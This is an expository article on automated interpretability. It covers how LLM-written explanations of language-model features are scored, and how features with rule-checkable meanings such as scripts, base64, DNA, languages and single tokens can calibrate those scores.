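# Calibrating explanation scores on language-model features whose meaning can be checked independently

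## How language-model features are explained and how the explanations are scored

Automated interpretability uses language models to describe what the parts inside other language models respond to. A large model has too many parts for people to inspect one by one, so researchers have one model write a short description of each part and then have a model, often the same one, grade the description. These grades have become a standard way to compare interpretability tools, so it matters how good the grader is. Researchers can test the grader on parts whose meaning people can check without a model, such as a part that responds to Arabic script or to a single word.

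### Tokens, activations and features

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it turns every token into a long list of numbers. A neuron is one of the units that compute these numbers, and its activation on a token is the number it produces there. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to two or more unrelated concepts, so a short description of one is bound to leave something out.

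Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to get around this. An SAE is a small network that rewrites a model's list of activations $x$ as a sum:

$$x \approx f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots + f_n d_n$$

Each $d_i$ is a fixed direction the SAE has learned, and $f_i$ measures how strongly that direction is present on the current token. Training pushes nearly all the $f_i$ to zero. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) used SAEs with up to 131,000 directions on Google's Gemma 2 9b model, and typically only a few dozen directions were active at once. Researchers call each direction, together with its activation, a latent. The word "feature" means anything inside the model whose activation is one number per token, including both neurons and latents.

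The following example shows this on a short text, using numbers from a demonstration that Paulo and colleagues put in the prompt for their explaining model.

| Token | and | he | was | over | the | moon | to | find |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

This passage alone doesn't show whether the feature responds to the moon, to happiness or to figures of speech. The other passages in the demonstration show that it responds to figures of speech, because it is also active on "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye". An explanation is a short description of what a feature responds to, and the one in the demonstration is about common idioms in text with a positive tone.

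### The explain-then-score loop

The method dates from May 2023, when Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI published *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of the much smaller GPT-2 XL and to score the explanations. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes the steps. The OpenAI team ran 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens through GPT-2 XL and recorded how strongly each neuron activated on each token. For each neuron, they took the five excerpts with the highest single-token activations and showed them to GPT-4 as a list of tokens, each with its activation beside it. GPT-4 wrote an explanation. Then, given only the explanation and some unseen excerpts, GPT-4 predicted the neuron's activation on every token. The score was the correlation between the predicted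 and real activations.

The team did this for all 307,200 neurons. According to OpenAI's announcement of the same title, over 1,000 neurons (about a third of one percent) have explanations that score at least 0.8, but the vast majority of the explanations score poorly.

Later work kept the loop but changed parts of it. Lee and colleagues noticed that the token-by-token list takes four times as many tokens as the plain text and is hard to read, so they showed the explainer ordinary text with the important words in brackets or in a list underneath. Paulo and colleagues used a similar layout for SAE latents, with 40 passages of 32 tokens per latent instead of five excerpts.

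They also found that the explanation depends on which passages the explainer sees. On average, a sample from the whole range of activations worked better than the strongest passages, but the results varied by latent. For one latent, the strongest passages led the explainer to write about buffers, in the sense of things that separate or protect. The broad sample produced a description that also included "buff" and the television character Buffy, and was better at picking out activating passages (93% accuracy against 74%). For another latent, the strongest passages produced a clear description about food and leftovers with 89% accuracy, while the broad sample produced a confused one about prepositions and possession with 54%, close to guessing.

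According to van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, most evaluations of how interpretable SAEs are still relied on this loop as of July 2026. Much of the software has a common origin. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, traces the scoring code on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, to the predecessor of delphi, the library that Paulo and colleagues released through the research group EleutherAI. Neuronpedia also still uses the 2023 format. Its page for one unit in GPT-2 small shows an explanation that gpt-4-turbo wrote in the OpenAI style, which is essentially that nothing in particular activates the unit, and lets users generate another with claude-4-5-haiku.

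Some newer systems generate explanations differently. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) turns the feature's internal representation into words. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes an agent that forms a hypothesis, writes test sentences (some of them adversarial), runs them through the real SAE and revises the hypothesis. It stops once its accuracy reaches 80% and its confidence reaches 85%, or after three rounds by default. Both systems still rely on a language model's judgment. *SAEVerbalizer* uses it to filter explanations against marked passages, and the agent system uses it to criticize each hypothesis.

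### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

A scorer is the whole grading procedure, usually a language model plus a metric. Three kinds of score are common.

**Simulation** is the original one. If $a_t$ is the real activation on token $t$, $p_t$ the predicted one, and a bar marks an average over all tokens in all the test passages, the score is the Pearson correlation

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(p_t - \bar p)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (p_t - \bar p)^2}}$$

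The correlation r runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means the predictions are of no use. In the "over the moon" passage, a simulator given the explanation "common idioms" might predict 8 on each of the three idiom tokens and 0 elsewhere, which gives r = 0.95. Predicting 80 instead of 8 would give the same score, because correlation doesn't depend on scale. Given the wrong explanation, "mentions of the moon", the simulator might predict 10 on "moon" and 0 elsewhere, which still gives r = 0.72. Only further passages that mention cows but not the moon expose the mistake. The usual practice is top-and-random sampling, which mixes the passages that activate the feature most strongly with randomly drawn ones.

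**Detection** drops the token-level prediction. The scorer sees several passages and says which of them activate the feature. Chen writes the score as balanced accuracy:

$$\text{BA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\text{share of activating passages accepted} + \text{share of non-activating passages rejected}\big)$$

Paulo and colleagues include a worked example in their scorer's prompt, with five passages and an explanation about positions in American football, "specifically the tight end position". The answer key marks two passages as activating, one about the tight end Rob Gronkowski and one about a tackle and a guard, which are other positions. A scorer that applied the explanation literally would accept the first and reject the second. It would also reject the three non-activating passages, so its balanced accuracy would be (½ + 1)/2 = 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

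Other papers would report a different number for the same answers, so a "detection score" of 0.8 is hard to interpret without knowing the formula. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) uses plain accuracy, which would be 0.80. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) shows its judge four active and four inactive passages and takes the harmonic mean of the two shares, which would be 0.67. Van der Ben and colleagues use the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a random activating passage ranks above a random non-activating one. With bare yes-or-no answers, this equals balanced accuracy.

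In **fuzzing**, each passage has some tokens marked, and the scorer classifies whether those tokens fit the explanation. Balanced accuracy uses the same formula, with correctly and incorrectly marked passages in place of activating and non-activating ones. In the football prompt, three passages have the right words marked and two have the wrong ones. One of those two has "about" and "men" marked in a sentence about coaches, and the other has "defensive" marked. A scorer that accepts all three correctly marked passages but also accepts the one with "defensive" marked gets (1 + ½)/2 = 0.75. Some pipelines put the wrong marks on activating passages, and others put them on non-activating passages.

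Cost explains much of the shift away from simulation. Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 features on 100 passages each with Llama 70b costs about $590 by detection, $680 by fuzzing and $3,600 by the cheaper form of simulation. The three scores can also differ widely for a single explanation. An explanation of one of their latents, about web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. Fuzzing required recognizing a marked web address, which is easy, while simulation required predicting which parts of the address the latent was active on. Another explanation, about verbs that link a subject to further information, scored 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection because it identified the right kind of word but was far too vague about the context.

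### When the grader is also a language model

The scorer's predictions are checked against measured activations, so it cannot raise a grade just by approving of an explanation. But the scorer has to interpret the explanation to make those predictions, and the score can miss a mistake that the scorer shares with the explainer. In the football example, suppose the explainer writes "tight end" for a feature that also responds to tackles and guards, and the scorer reads the phrase just as loosely. The scorer then predicts that the feature activates on both activating passages, and the score rises from 0.75 to 1. A person who read the explanation literally would form a false belief about the feature, and the perfect score would appear to support it.

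There is some evidence that scores depend on the grader as well as on the explanation. When Paulo and colleagues had two models simulate from the same explanations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced higher scores on average than Llama 70b. Van der Ben and colleagues used one model, Gemini Flash, to write explanations, paraphrase them and score them, and warn that their scores may look too stable under paraphrase for that reason. On the reassuring side, Paulo and colleagues had people rate 81 explanations against passages. The rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. That is decent agreement, but it leaves plenty of room for error on any one feature. (The layout of the test items can also give the answers away, which is a separate problem.)

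A more direct approach is to find features whose meaning can be checked without a judge. An external check is a rule, word list or table of facts that determines whether a concept is present without using the scorer. For Arabic script, the rule is a set of character codes. A reference explanation is a text that states the concept correctly, such as "text in Arabic script". An anchor is a feature that a model learned naturally and that has both an external check and a reference explanation. Because the reference explanation is correct, any mistake in applying it is the scorer's, and the external check shows which tokens the scorer got wrong.

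Anchors differ from the functions in *FIND* (Schwettmann, Shaham and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of more than 2,000 functions built with known descriptions. One function, for example, maps each country to its capital unless the country is in South America. The correct description of a built function is certain, but the function may not resemble anything a model learns.

An anchor can support claims of different strengths. The weakest claim is that the concept is present in the text, and the external check is enough to settle it. A stronger claim is that the feature tracks the concept, which researchers test by comparing the check's results with the feature's activations. An even stronger claim is that the model uses the feature to represent the concept. To test that, researchers have to change the feature's activation and see whether the model's output changes as expected.

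One of these claims can be true when the other is false. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on periods. It might cause the model to start the next word with a capital letter, or it might count sentences, and its activations would look the same either way. Paulo and colleagues found a latent that makes Gemma produce words about reputation when it is active, although no simple description fits the inputs that activate it and its detection score is only 0.6. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's explanations from the 2023 OpenAI project separately for tracking and use. Even the most confident explanations had high error rates, and the neurons had little causal effect of the kind the explanations described. All three scores defined above measure tracking, so a high score is not evidence of use.

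### Specificity and sensitivity

A feature can fail to track a concept in two ways, and it takes two numbers to tell them apart:

$$\text{specificity} = \frac{\text{active tokens that show the concept}}{\text{all active tokens}}$$

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\text{active tokens that show the concept}}{\text{all tokens that show the concept}}$$

Sensitivity and specificity both depend on how large an activation must be to count as active. Many pipelines count any activation above zero. Raising the threshold can only lower sensitivity, and it often raises specificity.

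*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives a toy example that uses pictures instead of tokens. The pictures show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a neuron activates on the first three.

| Proposed concept | Specificity | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 |
| pet | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 |

If the correct explanation of a feature is "pet", specificity alone cannot distinguish it from "animal", which is too broad. A metric that uses only the feature's strongest activations measures only specificity, so it will accept "animal" as well. Measuring sensitivity alone would instead fail to rule out "dog", which is too narrow.

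The names of these measures vary between papers. Oikarinen and colleagues call the specificity column recall and the sensitivity column precision, because they treat the concept as a prediction of the activation. Researchers who treat the feature as a detector of the concept swap the two words. A July 2024 EleutherAI blog post follows the first convention. It describes a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", and says that the explanation "the word stop" has high recall and low precision, which here would be high specificity and low sensitivity. The word "sensitive" also varies in meaning. Paulo and colleagues call an explanation sensitive when it catches most of the activating passages, which is much closer to specificity as used here.

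## Checking script, base64 and DNA features with rules

The most detailed published examples of external checks come from *Towards Monosemanticity*, released in October 2023 by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at the AI company Anthropic. They trained SAEs on a very small language model, with a single layer and 512 neurons, and closely studied four features from an SAE with 4,096 features. One feature responds to Arabic script, one to Hebrew, one to base64 (a way of writing binary data as text using 64 characters), and one to DNA sequences written in the letters A, T, C and G.

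The team cared most about specificity, because low specificity shows that a feature is polysemantic. One neuron in their model, for example, responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A feature that is active almost only on one rare kind of text can't be such a mixture.

### Turning a rule into a score

For each kind of text, which they call a context, Bricken and colleagues wrote a small program that scores a string of text $s$:

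$$\text{score}(s) = \log \frac{P(s \mid \text{context})}{P(s)}$$

The top of the fraction is the probability of the string if the text is, say, DNA, and the bottom is its probability in the training data as a whole. A score above zero means the string is more likely in that context than in general. They chose a logarithm because they expected features to follow log-likelihoods. A feature in this model adds to the values from which the model computes its next-token probabilities, and those values are on a logarithmic scale.

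They estimated $P(s)$ by multiplying the overall frequencies of the tokens in the string. The estimate of $P(s \mid \text{context})$ depends on the context.

| Context | How the check models text in the context |
|---|---|
| DNA | Random letters, with probability 1/4 for each of A, T, C and G |
| Base64 | Random characters, with probability 1/64 for each base64 character and 10⁻¹⁰ for anything else |
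| Arabic, Hebrew | Bayes' rule, using the script that each character belongs to |

Suppose the model reads the DNA string TGGAGT as two tokens, TGG and AGT, each of which makes up one in a million tokens of the training data (a frequency invented for illustration). Then $P(s \mid \text{DNA}) = (1/4)^6 \approx 0.00024$ and $P(s) = 10^{-12}$, so the score is about 19, using natural logarithms. If a space is added between the two triplets and gets the same penalty of 10⁻¹⁰ as in the base64 model, the score drops to about −4, although a biologist would still call the string DNA.

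The word CAT shows the opposite problem. With the same invented frequency, it scores almost 10 as DNA by itself, so Bricken and colleagues always scored groups of at least two tokens when they looked for DNA.

For scripts, the calculation is simpler than it looks. Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(s \mid \text{Arabic})}{P(s)} = \frac{P(\text{Arabic} \mid s)}{P(\text{Arabic})}$$

so the frequencies of the individual tokens cancel out. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, keeps Arabic characters in a few known blocks. If every character in the string is in one of those blocks, the team set $P(\text{Arabic} \mid s)$ to 1, and otherwise to 10⁻¹⁰. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens, so a purely Arabic string scores about 6.6 and any other string about −16. With only two possible values, this is a yes-or-no rule in disguise.

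For a token that holds only part of a character, the team instead sampled places where the token occurs and used the share that were in Arabic. A cutoff at zero is lenient for these tokens, since any with more than 0.13% of their occurrences in Arabic will pass.

A feature's activation on a token can depend on the text before it. For example, a feature may be more active near the end of a long Arabic passage. The team therefore scored strings of different lengths ending at the token and gave the token the highest of those scores.

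### The Arabic feature

Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the Arabic feature is active, about 620 times its share of the data. The feature's specificity, as defined earlier, is therefore 81% if any activation above zero counts as active.

The share of tokens in Arabic script rises from 25% where the feature is barely active to 98% where its activation is above 5. Even 25% is nearly 200 times the share of Arabic in the data, but someone who looked only at weak activations would reasonably doubt the label. Bricken and colleagues argue that strong activations matter more because, in a one-layer model, a feature's effect on the output is roughly proportional to its activation. When they weighted each token by the feature's activation, most of the total came from Arabic text.

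Sensitivity is weaker. In randomly chosen Arabic passages, the feature missed five occurrences of the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the". A different Arabic feature was active in exactly those places. (This resembles feature absorption, in which a narrower feature takes over some of the cases that a broader one would be expected to cover.)

The other gap comes from the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Many Arabic characters don't have a token of their own, so the tokenizer splits each of them into two tokens. The main feature is typically active only on the second token, and another feature is active on the first.

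The team summarized sensitivity and specificity in one number by correlating the feature's activation with the yes-or-no result of the check over 40 million tokens. The correlation was 0.74. If the feature were either on or off, that correlation and a specificity of 81% would imply a sensitivity of about 68%. Activations are graded, so this is only a rough estimate, but it suggests that the feature fails to activate on a sizeable minority of Arabic tokens.

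Looking at individual neurons would not have revealed any of this. The team searched the 20 examples that most strongly activated each neuron for Arabic script and found only one Arabic example across all the neurons. The neuron whose activity best matches the feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a small part.

### What ablation and pinning add

All the evidence so far concerns when the feature is active. As the periods example in the previous section showed, such evidence doesn't establish how the model uses the feature.

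A match between a feature and a rule is weak evidence about the model, at least when the rule is very simple. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in their model, which destroyed whatever the model had learned, and then trained an SAE on the shuffled model. The SAE still contained many features that respond to single tokens, such as "span" and "file". The team could make little sense of the other features, but the single-token ones would pass a simple rule, even though they reflect patterns in the text and nothing that the model learned.

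The team ran two tests in which they changed the feature and measured the effect on the model's output. In the ablation test, they ran a passage through the model, removed the Arabic feature's contribution at every token, then completed the computation. In an Arabic passage, this made the model worse at predicting the tokens in Arabic script. The only tokens it predicted better were punctuation marks that Arabic shares with other scripts. The effects were larger where the feature had been more active.

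In the pinning test, they prompted the model with the numbers from 1 to 10, separated by commas, which have an obvious continuation. They then held the Arabic feature at its highest observed value while the model continued the text, and the output fit the interpretation of the feature.

These results are persuasive because the SAE was trained only on the model's activations, not its output, so nothing forced a feature that is active on Arabic text to make Arabic text more likely. If the SAE had merely picked up a pattern in the data, there would be no reason to expect a feature's activations to match its effect on the output. The tests are also easier to interpret here than in a larger model, where many later layers can alter or cancel a feature's effect.

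Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, show that activations can be misleading in bigger models. They searched Gemma 2 2B for features that trigger translation, using prompts in different languages, and found 22 that were reliably active in all four search settings. They then doubled each feature's activation, or set it to zero, and measured translation quality. Only one of the 22 had a consistent effect. Doubling it raised the quality score by 2.3 to 5.2 points across the four settings, and setting it to zero lowered the score in all of them. The other 21 had effects that were small or changed direction between settings. The same procedure on Gemma 3 4B also produced 22 features, only one of which worked consistently.

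An anchor for testing a scorer doesn't have to pass an ablation test, because the usual scores measure only tracking.

### When the check is wrong and the feature is right

The correlations for the other three features vary a lot. The team also trained a second model on the same data from a different random starting point. The table compares each feature with the feature in the second model that has the most similar activations.

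| Feature | Correlation with the check | Correlation with the closest feature in the second model | Known sources of disagreement with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA | 0.8 | 0.92 | The check rejects spaces and punctuation |
| Arabic | 0.74 | 0.91 | Other features cover "al-" and the first pieces of split characters |
| Hebrew | 0.55 | 0.92 | Another feature covers the first pieces of split characters, and the check rejects shared punctuation |
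| Base64 | 0.38 | 0.85 | The check accepts hexadecimal strings, and another feature covers digits |

The base64 feature agrees poorly with its check, but much of the disagreement seems to come from the check. A very similar feature appeared in a separately trained model, which would be unlikely if the feature responded to base64 and a lot of noise. The first column of numbers therefore doesn't rank the features by how clean they are.

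The DNA feature is better at finding DNA than the rule is, though it may be inactive on the first few tokens of a sequence. Bricken and colleagues looked at random examples in which the feature and the rule disagreed. In all but two, the feature was active on real DNA text that fell outside the rule's strict four-letter alphabet. Some of it contained spaces, as in TGG AGT. In another example, the feature was active on 5'-, which isn't DNA but a mark that biologists write at the start of a sequence. When the team removed the feature, the model got worse at predicting the DNA letters that came next.

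The Hebrew check has a similar fault. Spaces and punctuation marks inside a Hebrew sentence belong to other Unicode blocks, so the check classifies them as non-Hebrew even where the feature is strongly active. Whether these count as errors depends on what "Hebrew text" means, since a person asked to mark the Hebrew part of a page would probably include the commas.

The likelihood ratio for base64 is too broad. It compares base64 only with average text, so it also gives high scores to other strings that look nothing like average text. Hexadecimal strings, which use the digits and the letters A to F, pass the base64 check easily, even though the model has a separate feature for them. Bricken and colleagues think the ratio's breadth explains most of the low correlation.

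### One base64 feature becomes three

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs of several sizes on the same model. The smallest had 512 features, one of which seemed to be active on every token of base64 text. The SAE with 4,096 features had three base64 features that together seemed to cover the same tokens, and the one with 16,384 had many more. The team calls this feature splitting.

Two of the three base64 features were fairly easy to understand. One responds mainly to letters and the other to digits. This distinction again comes from the tokenizer, since base64 text itself is close to random. The tokenizer joins neighbouring digits into one token, so it would split the string Bq89mp into Bq, 89 and mp, never into Bq, 8, 9 and mp. A single-digit token is therefore never followed by another digit, and the digit feature boosts digits much less as the next token.

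The third feature had no obvious rule. It was active on some base64 strings but not on others that looked similar. The clue was that it responded particularly to the token ICAgICAg, which is six spaces encoded in base64. The team decoded the strongest examples for each of the three features, and only the third feature's examples contained stretches that decoded into readable text. So this feature responds to base64 that encodes ordinary text rather than images or other data.

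A researcher who found only the third feature and used it as an anchor would probably write "base64 strings" as the reference explanation. A character rule would seem to confirm this with high specificity, because nearly everything that activates the feature would pass. But the explanation leaves out half of the feature's meaning. A scorer tested with it would predict activity on all base64 text, including encoded images, and many of those predictions would be wrong. These errors would look like the scorer's, although the reference explanation caused them.

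The letter feature has a milder version of the same problem. "Base64 strings" describes it well, but the feature doesn't fire on single digits inside those strings, so a token-by-token scorer would mark the description down at each digit.

So mistakes in applying a reference explanation can all be attributed to the scorer only if the explanation is complete as well as true. High specificity can't establish completeness. The safeguard is to check whether the tokens that show the concept but don't activate the feature have something in common. In the base64 case they did, but the pattern was visible only after someone decoded the strings.

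Bricken and colleagues say these features were "cherry-picked to be easier to analyze". They thought it would be difficult to write a simple check for most of the features they found, such as one for text about fantasy games, so they relied on judgment instead. One team member rated how well 162 features and neurons could be interpreted, without knowing which were which, and language models did a similar job at a larger scale. The four hand-picked features, all from a one-layer model, show that rule-based checks can work, but they can't be used to estimate how often.

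### Language labels in larger models

Researchers have since taken a related approach to much larger models, using the language of a text as the concept. Collections of translated sentences already have language labels, so researchers don't need to write a rule. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* therefore uses languages as a simple test case with results that are easy to verify. One Gemma 2 feature in the paper had an automatic label about expressions of knowledge and understanding in technology and troubleshooting, but further testing showed that it responds to informal French. Comparing the feature's activity across languages would have immediately shown that the label was wrong.

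Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, used the same sentences in ten languages. Since the meaning stays fixed, a difference in activation between versions should come mainly from the language. They ranked features by a simple difference:

$$\nu = \text{mean activation in one language} - \text{average of the means in the other languages}$$

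One feature in Gemma 2 2B has a mean activation of 16.5 on Chinese, 4.7 on Japanese, 2.5 on Korean and 2.0 on Thai, with values close to zero for the other six languages. The average over the nine languages other than Chinese is about 1.1, so ν is about 15.4. The feature is clearly related to Chinese, but it also activates on Japanese, which can't be seen from ν alone.

Deng and colleagues also tested whether such features respond to words or to the surrounding text by putting French and Korean nouns at the end of Spanish sentences. The Spanish feature was more active on these nouns than when they stood alone, and the French and Korean features were less active. A rule that looks up each word in a dictionary would therefore mislabel some of the Spanish feature's activity. Removing the top two features for a language made the model's predictions much worse in that language and changed them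 much less in the others. In six layers of Gemma 2 2B, however, the second-ranked French feature was also one of the top two Spanish features, so calling it "French" is at best incomplete.

Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, counted how often a feature is active and ignored how strongly. For each feature in Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, they measured the share of tokens that activate it in each of 15 languages. They rescaled the shares to add up to 1, which gives $p_1, \dots, p_{15}$, and computed the entropy:

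$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

The entropy is 0 if the feature is active in only one language and about 2.7 if it is equally active in all 15. To qualify, a feature had to be active on more than 10% of the tokens and in at least 98% of the examples in some language, and no other language could reach half of that language's rate. Out of about two million features, 540 qualified.

On their own, these cutoffs are loose enough to admit a feature that is active on 20% of Japanese tokens and on 9% of the tokens in each of the other 14 languages. With equal amounts of text in every language, that feature would have a sensitivity of 20% and a specificity of only 14%. The features the team found are surely much better than this on average. When the team used them to identify the language of new texts, the features did only slightly worse than fastText, a standard tool for this task. But that test combines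 many features, so it can succeed even if some of them are poor.

One "Japanese" feature is most active on pieces of Bulgarian words, and a "Turkish" one is most active on verb endings in Romance languages such as Spanish. Of two "English" features in the last layer, one responds to conversation and storytelling and the other to formal writing. As with base64, the "English" label is correct but too broad.

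The same team ran the kind of automatic explanation and scoring described earlier on all 540 features. Median accuracy was 0.75 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing, about what Paulo and colleagues found for features in general. The explainer saw only the strongest examples, so its descriptions often missed the weaker ones. A feature with a known language label may still not get a good explanation, and a middling score could be due to the explainer, the scorer or the label.

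### Language or script?

A language label and a script rule usually agree. Nearly all Hindi in a typical dataset, for example, is written in Devanagari. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* by rewriting sentences in Latin letters. They used the entropy method to find the features associated with each language, once for the original text and once for the rewritten version.

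The two sets hardly overlapped, though they should have been nearly the same if the features represented the language. The overlap, measured as the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either, was typically below 0.3. The rewritten text also didn't activate the features for English, which uses Latin letters too. Shuffling the words made much less difference, and for languages with their own script the overlap often stayed above 0.7. The pattern held in models with up to 9 billion parameters, even though the larger ones could translate the rewritten text fairly well.

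A feature that passes a check for "Hindi" may therefore respond only to Hindi in Devanagari. The label was right for every text in the original corpus, and only Hindi written in another script could show that it was too broad.

*The Latin Substrate* (2026) cites an analysis that seems to conflict with Verma and colleagues' result, in which the same sentence in two scripts activated substantially overlapping features. The two results are probably compatible, because that analysis covered all the features a sentence activates, and many of those relate to its meaning, which doesn't change with the script. Verma and colleagues looked only at the features that pick out one language. Serbian offers a cleaner comparison because it has both a Cyrillic and a Latin alphabet, and *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) uses it to test automatic labels.

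*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, points out that one group of researchers looks for language features to remove them from a search engine's representations, while another looks for them to control which language a model writes in. The two groups also work on different kinds of model, so a good language feature for one may be useless to the other.

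### Choices in building a check

Anyone who wants to build a check of this kind has to make four decisions, and each can change the result by a lot.

**Rule or likelihood ratio.** A plain rule is enough for scripts, because the characters alone identify them, and the likelihood ratio reduces to a rule there anyway. The likelihood ratio is more useful for base64 and DNA, whose characters also occur in ordinary words, because it accounts for how surprising the whole string is. However, it accepts any unusual string that fits the alphabet. A sensible fix for base64 would be to compare the string with hexadecimal as well as average text, and to accept it only if base64 is the best explanation. With either check, it is worth reading a sample of the disagreements before concluding that the feature is at fault.

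The Arabic feature's specificity is 81% at an activation threshold of 0 and 98% at a threshold of 5, so a single figure means little without its threshold. The type of SAE matters too. As *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) describes, some SAEs set any activation below a learned cutoff to zero, with a separate cutoff for each feature. Others keep only the *k* largest activations on each token. In the second type, a feature can be inactive because the concept is absent or because other features were stronger, and the check can't distinguish these cases. It is safest to report specificity and sensitivity at several thresholds.

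A check that works on characters has to be translated into tokens, which is difficult when an Arabic letter is split across several tokens. Counting the letter as detected if the feature is active on any of its pieces would remove one of the two known gaps in the Arabic feature's sensitivity, but it would also hide the fact that the feature is inactive on some pieces. The choice should therefore depend on the purpose. The pieces matter a great deal for a scorer that predicts activations token by token, but hardly at all for one that judges whole passages.

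A feature's specificity depends on how common the concept is in the corpus. The Arabic feature's specificity is 81% in the training data, where Arabic is 0.13% of the text. If it were active on the same share of Arabic tokens and the same share of other tokens in every corpus, its specificity would be 99.6% in a corpus with equal amounts of 15 languages, including Arabic, and about 25% in a corpus with only 0.01% Arabic. Specificity will therefore be higher when measured on balanced sets of translated sentences, like those in the studies of language features, than on ordinary web text. Translated sentences also contain little or no computer code, base64 or DNA, so testing on them would never catch a feature that is wrongly active on such text.

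## Checking token and spelling features

Features that respond to a single token take almost no compute to check, less than any other anchors. Every token in a model's vocabulary has an ID number, so the check only compares the ID at each position with the target token's ID. It needs no likelihood ratio or table of Unicode blocks, and it can't be wrong about whether the token is there.

Someone still has to decide which token IDs to accept. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) point out in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* that a common word like "on" often has four tokens, with or without a capital letter and with or without a leading space. They found near-duplicate neurons for the same word that responded differently to these forms. The explanation "the word 'on'" can therefore be right for one neuron but too broad for its near-duplicate.

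### A token in every context, or only in some

Suppose a sample of text contains the token "short" 200 times, and a feature is active on 190 tokens, 188 of which are "short". (The numbers in this example and the next are invented.) The specificity is 188/190, or 99%, and the sensitivity is 188/200, or 94%. "The word 'short'" is a good reference explanation for this feature.

The feature from the EleutherAI blog post, which is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", is a harder case. Suppose "stop" occurs 1,000 times, 60 of them after one of those words, and the feature is active on 58 of the 60 and on two other tokens. For the explanation "the word 'stop'", specificity is 97% but sensitivity is under 6%. As with the base64 feature, the test would count the explanation's errors as the scorer's. Here, those errors are 942 predicted activations that never happen.

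Top-and-random sampling would probably miss the problem. If "stop" is one token in 10,000, only about 0.3% of random 32-token passages contain it, so the sample would rarely include a "stop" on which the feature is inactive. Whoever builds the test has to add such passages on purpose.

The rule can also use earlier tokens. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that seemed to depend only on whether the previous token contained a comma. When they reran their single-token tests with every label shifted by one position, they found many more such neurons, mostly in layers 4 to 6. A rule for the "stop" feature would need both the current token and the ones before it. The more conditions a researcher adds, the easier it is to fit the rule to chance patterns in the sample, so the final check should use new text.

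### Finding single-token features in bulk

Gurnee and colleagues wrote several hundred automatic tests for neurons. Each test gives every token a yes-or-no label, such as whether it is in capitals, contains a digit or is a plural noun. They then measured how much of the variation in a neuron's activation the label accounts for:

$$1 - \frac{(1-\beta)\,\sigma^2(v \mid y=0) + \beta\,\sigma^2(v \mid y=1)}{\sigma^2(v)}$$

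Here $v$ is the activation, $y$ is the label, $\beta$ is the share of tokens labelled "yes" and $\sigma^2$ is the variance. The value is 1 if the label completely determines the activation and 0 if the average activation is the same whatever the label. With a yes-or-no label, the value is the square of the ordinary correlation, so the Arabic feature's correlation of 0.74 would become 0.55.

The team applied the tests to neurons that recur in models trained from different random starting points, which are only 1–5% of all neurons. The most common kind responds to one word or piece of a word, and most of these are in the first two layers. Neurons for topics were much harder to test by rule, so the team used the source of each document and hand-labelled topics instead. Many neurons that looked interpretable stayed uncategorized, so the neurons that are easy to check are a skewed sample of those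 with a clear meaning.

In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) used the 20 tokens that activate each SAE latent most strongly. They required a gap between the highest and second-highest activations, measured as a fraction of the highest. They also required purity, meaning that one word and its variants fill most of the 20 places. The table shows the results for GPT-2 small at different cutoffs. The last column gives the share of latents whose Neuronpedia explanation contains the token itself.

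| Minimum gap | Minimum purity | Whole words only | Latents found | Explanation names the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | No | 7,171 | 52% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | No | 4,227 | 61% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | Yes | 364 | 64% |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | Yes | 148 | 81% |

They chose the third row. The 364 latents are about 0.12% of the nearly 295,000 in the model's 12 SAEs. That is plenty of anchors of this kind, but 91% of them are in the first layer.

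Both criteria use only the strongest activations, so the "stop" feature could pass them. The gap is the difference between the top two activations, even if both belong to forms of the same word, so a latent that responded equally to "short" and "Short" would have a gap of zero and fail.

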